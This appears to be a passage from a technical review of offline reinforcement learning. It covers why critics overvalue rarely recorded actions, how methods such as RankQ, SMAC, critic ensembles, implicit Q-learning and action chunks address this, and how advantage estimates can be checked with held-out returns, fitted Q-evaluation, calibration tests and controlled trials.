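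### Ranking actions and shaping slopes

*RankQ* trains the critic directly on the order of the actions. For a recorded action a⁺ from a successful episode and an alternative a⁻, it adds the loss

log(1 + exp(Q(s,a⁻) − Q(s,a⁺)))

which is large when the alternative scores higher. The alternatives are the recorded action with a little noise, the same action with twice as much noise, a random action, and an action taken from another record in the batch. The less noisy variants must also outrank the noisier ones. In failed episodes, the loss asks only that the recorded action beat a random one.

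Rarity drops out of the comparison between C and R. Suppose a batch contains only decisions at S, and a share p_C of the episodes with C and p_R of those with R succeed. The loss compares C with R in proportion to 0.99 × 0.01 × p_C and R with C in proportion to 0.01 × 0.99 × p_R. Considering only these pairs, the loss is smallest when

Q(S,C) − Q(S,R) = ln(p_C/p_R)

If C succeeds twice as often as R, this term favours a gap of 0.69 with C ahead, however few records R has. But if an operator rescues every episode after R, p_R rises to 1, and the term then favours R over any action that sometimes fails.

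On the cube-stacking log, *RankQ* reached 70.7% success after offline training and 94.0% after 800 more attempts online. It needed only four extra critic evaluations per step. On a larger version of the task, training took about 12 hours instead of 20. Its offline results on other tasks were uneven. When controlling a simulated hand that turns a pen, it succeeded 5% of the time after offline training, against 75% for Cal-QL, and caught up only after it began training online.

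*SMAC* regulates the slope of the critic instead of its level. Its extra loss is

κ E‖∇ₐQ(s,a) − α(s) g(s,a)‖²

where g estimates the slope of the logarithm of the data's density at action a, and α(s) is a learned scale. The idea comes from a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness as well as return. The best policy in that setting has a log-probability whose slope is proportional to the slope of Q. Values therefore fall away from well-covered actions. If C and R were two points on a continuous scale, with densities in the ratio 99 to 1, an exact match would put R below C by α(s) × ln 99, or 4.6α(s). The gap grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so it is far less sensitive to rarity than conservative Q-learning.

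The slope comes from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from recorded actions. The model can be steered towards actions from high-return episodes, which favours good rare actions but also mistakes in episodes that were rescued and still earned a high return. *SMAC* moved to online training without an initial drop in performance on all six tasks tested, and on four of them it reduced the cumulative shortfall from the best policy by 34% to 58% relative to the best competitor. In a separate test with existing offline methods, larger logs from a policy with 70% success did not prevent the drop.

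### The lowest of several critics

A penalty can instead depend on how much several critics disagree. If m critics give independent, normally distributed estimates with mean Q̄ and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average about

Q̄ − σ Φ⁻¹((m − π/8)/(m − π/4 + 1))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and π is the number 3.14. The multiplier of σ is 0.60 for two critics and 1.56 for ten.

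With the standard errors assumed earlier, taking the lowest estimate from ten critics would lower R by about 3.0 and C by 0.3. An R worth 12 would drop to 9.0 and still rank above C at 8.7, because the deduction depends on uncertainty, not on the ratio of probabilities. R now has to be better than C by about 2.7 to rank higher, and more records would reduce that threshold. Taking the lowest estimate also counteracts guesses about E, as long as the critics' guesses differ.

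In practice the critics' errors are not independent, because the critics train on the same records and often toward the same target. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains its critics as separate outputs of a single network with one common target. This takes little extra compute, but a target that is too high raises all the estimates together. When a real robot sorted objects it had not seen in training, using the lowest estimate still gave a higher success rate than using the average, and four critics did better than two. These results may be weak evidence about rare actions on familiar objects.

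Large groups of critics do not reliably stop runaway growth in value estimates. In *ACTIVE*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a method that uses the lowest estimate from 20 or 40 critics on simulated kitchen tasks. The estimates quickly diverged with both group sizes, and the policies learned nothing useful.

### Targets built from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids the guess about E by never asking for it. It trains a second network, V, on recorded actions only, with the expectile loss

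|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the recorded action is worth less than V and 0 otherwise, so an action better than V gets weight τ and a worse one gets 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions, as in one-step learning. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The target for Q is r + γV(s').

If the log contains only D at B, V(B) is 5 for any τ and R gets its correct value of 4.5. The choice of τ matters when the recorded actions differ. Take the earlier case in which nine of the ten visits to B earned 5 and one person tried something else and earned 15:

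| τ | V(B) | Q(S,R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

At τ = 0.9, R draws level with C on the strength of one record, which may have been luck.

Undeserved credit survives at any τ if the only records at B are an operator's.

Chen and colleagues found another weakness in 2025. Although the critic never evaluates an unseen action, V can fit Q's early training errors, and the targets then pass those errors from state to state. On a maze task, the critic of a variant called SQL diverged under settings that favour the best recorded actions. V can also overfit by copying Q at a state with very few records. Q − V is then close to zero for each of them, and weighted regression becomes plain imitation.

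One remedy trains several V networks and uses the lowest estimate in the target, r + γ minᵢ Vᵢ(s'). It computes the advantage by subtracting a chosen quantile of the V networks' estimates. With six networks, τ could rise to 0.99 on a maze task where a single network became unstable. A million training steps took 25.9 minutes instead of 22.3. The full method, which also changes how the actor learns, raised the score of implicit Q-learning from 64.4 to 80.1 on a hopping robot and from 60.6 to 78.4 on one maze. But on the hopping robot with half-trained and expert data, the score fell from 98.7 to 89.2, and the SQL version of the method scored lower on the maze where implicit Q-learning had improved.

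### Targets with less bootstrapping

A target can use several recorded rewards before it turns to the critic's estimate. An n-step return adds up n recorded rewards and then bootstraps. Peng's Q(λ) blends returns of every length, with λ between 0 and 1 setting how much weight the longer ones get. Working backwards along a recorded trajectory, it computes

Gᵢ = rᵢ + γ [(1 − λ) Q(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + λ Gᵢ₊₁]

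*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines the Peng's Q(λ) target with the conservative penalty. Without the penalty, and with a fixed log, the critic converges to the value of a mixed policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the actor otherwise. It also converges faster. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.7, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.73, compared with 0.9 for ordinary updates.

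The mixture reduces the error from missing data but increases undeserved credit. The table gives Q(S,R) in two cases where the true value for the actor is 4.5. In the first, the critic guesses 12 for E, and the log contains D, worth 5. In the second, the critic correctly values the actor's behaviour at B at 5, but the operator in the log earned 9.

| λ | Q(S,R) with a bad guess for E | Q(S,R) with a rescue at B |
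|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |

No single λ corrects both problems, because many rescues in a log call for a small λ and poor coverage calls for a large one. A log of robot practice may well have both.

Across 15 walking, running and hopping tasks, the 2026 method scored a total of 1,252, against 1,010 for conservative Q-learning, and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Three other multi-step targets gave faster learning for the first 200,000 updates, but performance then declined. The method adds little computation but needs unbroken stretches of trajectory. According to the paper, single-step updates may be better when the logged behaviour is poor, as one would expect from the mixture.

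Action chunks handle several steps differently. In *ALOE*, the critic rates a whole sequence of h actions, and its target is

y = Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ + γʰ Q(sₜ₊ₕ, a')

where the sum runs over the h recorded steps and a' is the next sequence that the current actor would choose. The recorded rewards belong to exactly the sequence under evaluation, so the critic does not credit one action with what somebody else did next. Bootstrapping also happens less often. If every bootstrap adds a bias of δ, the total is δ/(1 − γʰ), which at γ = 0.99 and h = 50 is about 2.5δ instead of 100δ. The disadvantage is coverage, because almost no sequence of 50 actions appears twice in a log.

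The value a mistake gets depends on where the chunk ends. If the chunk ends at B, the target uses the actor's own next sequence, worth 5, and R gets 4.5. If the chunk contains both R and the operator's repair, the pair gets 8.1. That value is right for an actor that can perform the whole sequence, but weighted regression then teaches the mistake along with the repair. The chunks in *ALOE* last about 1.7 seconds, so a long repair would fall outside the chunk that contains the mistake.

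Yang and colleagues bootstrapped the critic from the actor's next action sequence because values learned from recorded returns or recorded next actions can overrate actions that the current policy cannot carry out reliably. Their method had the highest success rate on four real tasks: packing a phone, folding laundry, sorting products and assembling a phone. Performance fell when they removed the actions from the critic's input. The full method also beat a version that both removed the actions and replaced bootstrapping with recorded returns. People still had to supervise the robot during data collection.

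### Layer normalisation and reweighting

Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of a network layer for each input:

h → (h − mean(h))/std(h)

usually followed by a learned scale and offset. Without those two extras, the rescaled vector of d numbers always has length √d. If it feeds the final linear layer, the value cannot exceed √d times the length of that layer's weights, however extreme the action. This addresses the runaway growth that Yue and colleagues found at extreme actions. It does not stop borrowing, since C and R can still have nearly identical features. It costs almost nothing.

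The evidence in *ACTIVE* is mixed. The official version of SQL applies layer normalisation to V together with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With both removed, the critic diverged at the setting that suits mazes. With both in place, it lasted longer, but Chen and colleagues report that it could still diverge. Because the two techniques were removed together, their separate effects are unknown.

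Reweighting targets borrowing instead. In the third explanation, a penalty on separating C from R left R at about 6.7 because R had only 1% of the loss. Counting each record of R 99 times gives the two actions equal weight and lowers R to about 4.6. *RankQ* does something similar with its ranking loss. On maze tasks, where successful steps made up less than 5% of a typical batch, *RankQ* gave their ranking terms 20 times the weight.

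Giving R extra weight adds no information, because R still has ten records and a sampling error of 1.90. If the target for R is an inflated 10.8, the extra weight makes the critic fit that number more closely. That may be why wide weighting stopped clearly helping in Fu and colleagues' experiments once the experiments included sampling error again.

The weights should also not be used to estimate V. If V(S) is averaged over records weighted so that C and R count equally, it falls from 8.955 to 6.75. The advantage of R then rises from −4.455 to −2.25, even though both action values are correct.

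### Learning state values separately

Some methods learn V(s) as a separate function instead of averaging Q. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares two families of these methods.

QV-learning trains both Q and V towards r + γV(s'). Every visit to a state updates V, whichever action followed, so V needs fewer samples than an average over separately learned action values. In a test with four states, QV-learning's lead over a method that learns only Q grew with the number of actions, although QV-learning's updates were noisier. On a fixed log, V learns the value of the behaviour policy, as in one-step learning, and the target contains no estimate for E.

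QVMAX, a variant meant to learn the best policy, trains V(s) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s',a'). Daley and colleagues prove that it is generally biased, because the recorded reward and next state depend on which action the behaviour policy took. If R were worth 12, V(S) would be 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 12 = 9.03 instead of 12. On concentrated data this bias also gives some protection against overestimation, because an inflated estimate of 10.8 for R would raise V(S) only to 9.02. Their corrected version trains V(s) towards maxₐ Q(s,a), so it would pass the whole 10.8 to earlier states. In their tests it was no better than Q-learning and often slower.

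The second family learns V and an advantage output and adds them to obtain Q. Dueling Q-learning subtracts the mean of the advantage outputs:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + Adv(s,a) − meanₐ′ Adv(s,a')

Every update to one action's value also changes V, which changes the values of all the other actions. With two actions and a table of values, an update that raises Q(S,C) by 1 raises Q(S,R) by a third. Starting from zero, training Q(S,C) up to 9 raises Q(S,R) to 3 before the critic has trained on any records of R. With 18 actions, the fraction is nearly a half. The design therefore builds in some of the borrowing from the third explanation, although in a table the records of R eventually correct it.

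Regularised dueling Q-learning, a new variant, drops the subtraction used in dueling Q-learning and adds a penalty of ½V(s)² + ½Σₐ Adv(s,a)² to the loss. It clearly outscored ordinary and dueling deep Q-learning on all five games in a small Atari-like benchmark, using the same network as the dueling version and only slightly more computation. All of the agents learned online, not from offline data.

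The advantage outputs of both designs differ from the advantage A(s,a) under a policy. If the correct values are 9 for C and 4.5 for R, dueling Q-learning with advantage outputs that start at zero settles on +2.25 for C and −2.25 for R. The regularised version, in its tabular form, gives 4.5 and 0. The true advantages under the behaviour policy are +0.045 and −4.455. The difference between the two actions is 4.5 in every case, so they are still ranked correctly. But anyone who uses these outputs in exponential weights, or uses their sign to label an action good or bad, should first subtract their average under the policy.

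### Remedies against the four explanations

| Remedy | Selected noise | Missing data | Shared weights | Undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative penalty | Lowers R, lucky or not | Removes unseen actions from targets | Lowers R without separating it properly | Lowers R only if it is rare |
| Density penalty, log-wide threshold | No effect on recorded actions | Removes unseen actions from targets | Stops growth through unseen actions | No effect |
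| Action ranking | Little effect | Lowers unseen alternatives to successful actions | Separates successful actions from alternatives | Adds credit if rescues count as successes |
| Slope matching | Lowers thinly covered actions | Slopes unseen values towards the data | Limits steep false slopes | Adds credit if rescued episodes have high returns |
| Lowest of several critics | Helps if critics' errors differ | Helps if their guesses differ | No effect on borrowing they share | No effect |
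| Implicit Q-learning | Worse as τ rises | Removes unseen actions from targets | Early errors can still spread | Keeps the operator's credit |
| Peng's Q(λ) | Less selection in targets as λ rises | Shrinks the error as λ rises | Weakens the feedback loop | Adds credit as λ rises |
| Action chunks | Fewer steps over which bias builds up | Fewer guesses, each on thinner data | Little effect on borrowing | Credits only a repair inside the chunk |
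| Layer normalisation | No effect | Limits the size of guesses | Stops some runaway growth, not borrowing | No effect |
| Reweighting | No effect | Fits a wrong target more closely | Reduces borrowing | Fits the inflated target more closely |
| Separate V and advantage outputs | Little effect | Little effect | Adds borrowing early in training | No effect |

Unlike these remedies, the corrected target in PACT was designed to remove undeserved credit from a recorded mistake. It depends on a record of when the operator took over.

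### Gains that do not show a more accurate advantage

Most of the results are scores for a whole policy, which can rise even if the estimates for rare actions don't improve. Flow Actor-Critic's gains on OGBench come from a penalty aimed at unseen actions. Chae and colleagues also had the critic pick the best of up to 50 proposed actions, and performance held steady with the penalty but got worse without it. This is good evidence that unseen actions no longer receive inflated values, but the test did not measure actions with only a few records separately.

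The total for Peng's Q(λ) has the same limitation. Peng's Q(λ) also evaluates a mixture of policies, which would lower an actor's apparent advantage even if every estimate were exact. *ACTIVE* plots the average Q-value over a batch, which would show that a critic is diverging, but an error on a rare action would barely change it.

*RankQ* tests its critic's ordering and finds that it ranks successful actions above the alternatives more often than its competitors do. But those alternatives are the same synthetic types that its loss trains on. In its benchmark comparisons, two simple methods run with the released code for Cal-QL reached nearly 100% on a maze where the original paper had reported about 0% and 65%, so a gain over a weak baseline may reflect tuning.

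*SMAC* reports smoother online learning, the stage when the agent can start to correct its own errors. *ALOE* comes closer to the question by comparing the critic's scores for different actions in similar situations. The critic scored actions that led to success higher than those that led to failure, and careful insertion higher than deliberate shaking. However, the comparison does not group actions by how many records each has.

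Daley and colleagues measured errors against known true values, which few of the other studies could do. Their behaviour policy chose every action equally often, so the test contained no rare actions.

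## Ways to check an advantage estimate

Outside small test problems, nobody knows the true values, so a check must use the log or new trials. The log can show whether a critic agrees with recorded outcomes, how noisy those outcomes are, and which actions have records. It cannot show what the untried action E would earn at B, or what a robot would earn there if no operator stepped in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that, without online tests, it is hard to know whether a learned policy is better. It recommends that offline projects also report data coverage, the distribution of rewards and how well a model predicts held-out behaviour.

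### Comparing the critic with recorded returns

The easiest check is to compare Q(s,a) with the Monte Carlo return that followed the same step, using episodes the critic never trained on. If a rare action appears ten times in the training data and the critic learns the average of those ten returns, the critic's estimate will match that average even if the returns were high by luck. The held-out data must consist of whole episodes, because steps in the same episode share later rewards.

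The next step is to group the held-out steps by how often similar actions occur in similar states, and to average the gap Q − G within each group. For continuous actions, the density from a model trained to imitate the log can replace the count. Without the grouping, a gap of 6.3 on R would add only 0.06 to the average gap at S.

A held-out fifth of the log contains only two returns for R, and their average has a standard error of 4.2. Pooling the held-out returns for the rare actions of 50 states like S gives 100 returns and reduces the standard error to 0.6. This is enough to detect a typical gap of 6.3, but it doesn't show which states are responsible.

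A positive gap is still ambiguous. Let Qπ be the true value if the trained policy acts after the action, and Qβ the true value if the people in the log carry on as they did. Then

Q − G = (Q − Qπ) + (Qπ − Qβ) − (G − Qβ)

Q − Qπ is the inflation, Qπ − Qβ is the trained policy's improvement over the people, and G − Qβ is random variation, which averages to zero over many held-out returns. For example, if the true value of E is 12, the critic's estimate for R is correct and the whole gap of 6.3 is improvement.

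After a rescue, the gap can be zero even when the value overestimates the return the actor would get alone, so Liu and colleagues could not have detected undeserved credit from the bias they measured for PACT.

Training a second critic on the recorded next actions removes part of the ambiguity, because this critic evaluates the behaviour policy. Qπ and Qβ are then the same, so any lasting gap between its estimates and the returns in held-out data is an error.

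### A fresh critic for a frozen policy

Fitted Q-evaluation freezes the actor and trains a new critic for it, with targets r + γ Q(s',π(s')). The new critic's average value over starting states estimates the policy's return. Because the actor is fixed, it isn't optimized against the new critic's errors. Suppose the actor takes E because the old critic's estimate was 12. If new estimates scatter around 5 with the standard deviation of 3.75 assumed earlier, the new critic ranks R above C only when its estimate exceeds 10, which happens about 9% of the time.

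In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) compared critics' value estimates with measured returns on simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained 256 policies and ran each for 100 episodes to find its true value. The critics learned during training overestimated the value of nearly all the policies. The errors were largest for D4PG, whose actor follows the critic with nothing to keep it close to the data. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's critics gave the worst policies the highest values.

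Fitted Q-evaluation reduced the overestimation for every algorithm. For methods that stay near the data, its ranking of policies correlated above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, large overestimates remained and the ranking was poor.

*RoboFQE* (2026) later found the same weakness when evaluating robot policies that act on camera images. It added a random policy that never succeeded to a set of trained ones. The random policy's actions were absent from the data, and the critic gave it a positive value that placed it among the trained policies.

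*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) addresses a different problem, caused by rare state-action pairs. Each round of fitted Q-evaluation fits best on the pairs that are most common in the log, but the usual argument that errors shrink applies to the states the policy visits. The paper weights each record by how often the policy would visit its pair, relative to how often that pair appears in the log.

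In the two-state example from the third explanation, the value estimates grew without limit when the second state supplied less than a sixth of the updates. A policy starting in the first state makes 1 discounted visit there and 0.9 to the second, so weighting updates by discounted visits would give the second state 47% of the weight, and the estimates would converge.

Similar weights can be applied directly to the recorded rewards, without a critic. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects such weights after training, which cut the average error in policy value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task. These figures are for whole policies, so the estimate for a rare action could still be wrong.

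### Disagreement between critics

Comparing two critics trained on separate halves of the episodes directly measures sampling noise. In the two-action example, each half has five records of R, and the two estimates differ with a standard deviation of 3.8. Half of that, 1.9, is the standard error for all ten records. Comparing critics that share all the data and differ only in their random starting weights does not measure this noise, but disagreement between them at B can show that the value of E is a guess.

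Agreement proves less than disagreement. Both halves contain the same operator's rescues, and both networks may borrow R's value from C.

A similar test can flag unseen actions. In *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022) trained several networks to predict the next state and treated a large spread in their predictions as a sign that a state-action pair lay outside the data. Three of the four offline RL methods they tested mostly chose actions with a low spread. The fourth, which trains partly on simulated data from such networks, sometimes chose actions with a higher spread.

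One study tested whether critics could rank actions. For each state, it collected actions from four methods, added noise to them, and compared each critic's ranking with that of the critic from a strong agent trained online. Across nine datasets, the average rank correlations were between −0.06 and 0.16. Many of the best-scoring methods had correlations close to zero, so a method's good score doesn't show that its critic ranks actions well. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the reference critic, which was also learned.

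### Calibration tests

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to values. They group states with the same predicted value and check whether the average bootstrapped target in each group matches the prediction:

v(s) = E[r + γ v(s') | v(s)]

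The same test works for Q if each state-action pair takes the place of a state.

An accurate critic passes the calibration check, but an inaccurate one can too, because errors within a group may cancel. For example, one critic in the third explanation gives both C and R a value of 8.955. Both actions fall into one group, whose average target is also 8.955, so the critic is perfectly calibrated even though it overvalues R. Grouping by rarity as well as predicted value would reveal the error, since the average target for R alone is 4.5. It would not reveal a bad guess for E, because that guess raises the target and the estimate together.

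Van der Laan and Kallus bound the value error by a multiple of two terms, the calibration error and the error that remains after the best possible relabelling of the critic's outputs. Relabelling can correct a wrong scale, but it cannot separate C from R once the critic gives them the same value. In synthetic tests with training stopped early, it cut the squared value error by about 20%. On a hopping robot, recalibrating a better-trained critic lowered the calibration error by about 22%, but the error in policy values barely changed.

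### Choosing a policy without running it

A team with many trained policies may only need to find a good one, which is easier than estimating any value accurately. Paine and colleagues got the best rankings by using the average estimated value of the starting states. Ranking policies by the critic's average training error worked poorly, as expected, since a low Bellman error is weak evidence that the critic's values are accurate.

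Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, track statistics during training with conservative Q-learning. They diagnose overfitting if the average Q-value over the dataset rises and then falls, and they keep the latest checkpoint at the peak. They diagnose underfitting if the training errors stay large but shrink with a bigger network.

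On two real-robot tasks, this led to a larger policy network, which succeeded in 9 and 8 of 12 trials where the original had never succeeded. On a third task, the checkpoint near the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 trials and the next best in 4 of 9. Two equally good policies would produce a lead that large about one time in six. The method is also poor at detecting overestimated rare actions, because they hardly change a dataset average.

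Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argue that researchers had dismissed Bellman error partly because they measured it badly. Suppose R led to a state worth 10 half the time and to one worth 0 otherwise. Its value would still be 4.5, but each recorded target would be 9 or 0, and a perfect critic would show a squared error of 20.25. Their method, Supervised Bellman Validation, works as follows:

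1. Split the episodes into a training set (80%) and a validation set (20%).
2. Train each candidate critic on the training set.
3. For each critic, train a second network to predict its average target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s',a'), from s and a.
4. On the validation set, measure the squared difference between the critic and that prediction.

On each Atari dataset, each method ranked up to 100 candidate policies, and its top five received a score from 0% (the worst possible five) to 100% (the best possible five).

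| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Ordinary Bellman error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Weighted recorded returns | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (one dataset per game) | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

The performance of fitted Q-evaluation depended on its settings. On a bicycle-balancing task, the three policies it ranked highest scored 0.239 with one training configuration and 0.878 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In three of four cases, it ranked its own training algorithm first.

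Supervised Bellman Validation took almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end processors, and it cannot yet tune actor-critic methods. Its guarantee also weakens as the rarest state-action pair becomes scarcer in the data. At γ = 0.9, the value error may be 100 times the Bellman error if that pair makes up 1% of the data, and there is no bound if any pair is missing. Choosing the evaluator remains a research problem, which *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) address.

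### How a wrong sign reaches the policy

Small errors in advantage estimates are worth checking because they can change which actions advantage-filtered cloning imitates. In the strictest form of this method, the actor imitates only recorded actions whose estimated advantage is positive. With R inflated to 10.8, only R's estimated advantage is positive, so the filter discards all 990 records of C and keeps the ten of R. The actor then learns to take R every time.

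*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) found that most advantage estimates lie close to zero, where random error can flip their sign. C's true advantage is 0.045. If a separate network estimated V(S) with an error of standard deviation 0.19, C's estimated advantage would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time, even with an exact Q.

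Their main experiments mixed 100,000 expert steps into a dataset of nearly 7 million, most of them poor. On a walking task, plain imitation scored 69 out of 1,000 and filtered imitation scored 502. Sampling the actor's training steps in proportion to their last estimated advantage raised the score to 828. With this sampling, an action usually had to look good twice before the actor copied it. This filters out temporary noise but not persistent errors, like the 10.8 for R.

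Grigsby and Qi also trained a car to climb a hill on data in which nine out of ten actions were deliberately bad. With the ordinary filter, the car learned to copy the bad actions. They attribute this to inflated values for those actions, which lay close together and received many consistent updates, but they did not test that cause separately. The bad actions were common, so the result does not show a critic overrating rare ones.

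One variant estimated each advantage several times and accepted an action only if the estimates passed a statistical test. The proportion of accepted actions changed more smoothly during training, but the final scores were no better. Such a test can't detect the critic's systematic errors, because the repeated estimates share them.

### Trials from the same state

The direct test of an advantage follows from the definition of Q: return to state S, take C or R, let the trained policy act from then on, and record the return. Many repetitions of each give the two values. To detect a true gap Δ between two actions whose returns have standard deviation σ, with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of trials per action is about

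n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

With σ = 6, a gap of 4.5 needs about 28 trials per action and a gap of 1 about 565.

Pairing trials reduces the number needed. In a simulator, a trial of C and a trial of R can use the same random numbers, so the same disturbances affect both. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.5, 14 pairs are enough for the larger gap. On a real robot, someone has to rebuild the scene by hand, so the pairing is less exact.

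Testing many actions further increases the number of trials needed. If 20 rare actions were all exactly as good as C, separate tests at the 5% level would find at least one false difference about 64% of the time. Lowering the level to 0.25% per test prevents most of these errors, but detecting a gap of 4.5 then takes about 53 trials per action.

The plan also depends on σ. An estimate of σ from ten returns can easily be off by a quarter, which alone can change the required number of trials by half. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends fitted Q-evaluation from the average return to the whole distribution, which could give a better estimate of σ, though that estimate would still depend on the log's coverage.

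### Separating skill from luck

Much of the spread in returns may have nothing to do with the action under test. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split a recorded return into the policy's average, the effect of the chosen actions and the effect of random transitions:

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [A(sₜ,aₜ) + γ B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)]

B, the luck term, is the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. In the earlier version of R that leads to a state worth 10 or 0 with equal chance, the return is 9 if the good state follows and the rest of the episode is average. That return is the sum of V(S) = 8.955, R's advantage of −4.455, and luck of 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5.

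The same formula applies to a rescue at B, where the operator earns 4 more than the actor would. The return of 8.1 equals 8.955 − 4.455 + 0.9 × 4, so the formula attributes the 3.6 to the operator's repair and leaves R's advantage at its true value.

Pan and Schölkopf fit the terms jointly to recorded sequences, requiring advantages to average to zero under the policy being judged and luck to average to zero over the possible next states. They prove that the solution is unique if the data can include every transition. If the log contains only the operator's repairs at B, the constraint on advantages can't fix the actor's average there, so the split is no longer determined.

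The luck constraint also needs transition probabilities, which a separate network learns. For R, it learns them from the same ten records. If eight of the ten happened to reach the good state, the network may learn an 80% chance of reaching it, and the method would then count the luck as skill. The method is better at removing luck that arises later, in well-covered states. If that luck made up three quarters of the variance, removing it would reduce σ from 6 to 3 and the 28 trials to 7.

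In tests on five simplified Atari-like games, leaving out the luck term made no difference in deterministic games but lowered scores in games with randomness. Leaving out the action effects as well lowered scores further. The agents gathered new data as they learned, so the results do not show how well the split works on a fixed log.

### A procedure

The table shows two of these checks applied to R in five situations from the two-action example. In the trials, the actor runs without an operator.

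| Situation | Critic's value for R | Average held-out return | Average return in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky records put R ahead of C | 9.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The critic guesses 12 for E | 10.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| R borrows part of C's value | 6.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| An operator rescues every visit to B | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| E really is worth 12 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

Held-out returns and trials cannot tell the top three rows apart, so the procedure adds checks that can.

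1. **Sort the held-out gaps by rarity.** If they average about zero over all rare actions and are positive only for those the critic prefers, selected noise is the likely cause. Critics trained on separate halves should then disagree about the same actions.
2. **Train a second critic on recorded next actions.** If a widespread gap disappears, it came from the actor's next actions. Few records of those actions, or strong disagreement about their values, point to missing data. If the values also grew throughout training, shared weights probably amplified the error. A real improvement by the actor would also make the gap disappear, so step 5 has to decide.
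3. **If the gap remains, give rare records more weight and train on Monte Carlo returns.** Estimates that move towards the held-out returns point to shared weights. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes poor coverage, which calls for more or more varied data, from a network that cannot represent the true values, which calls for a richer one. In the second case critics can agree confidently on a wrong answer.
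4. **Split the returns after rare actions by who was in control.** If they are high only when an operator took over, suspect undeserved credit, even if the gap in step 1 was zero.
5. **Run trials without the operator, starting with the rare actions the actor most prefers.** If the returns match the critic, the actor has found an improvement. If they fall short, the value was inflated, and the trial records can go into the next round of training.

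If trials are too dangerous, the cautious choice is to keep the actor's rate of taking R close to the rate in the log, at the risk of missing a real improvement.
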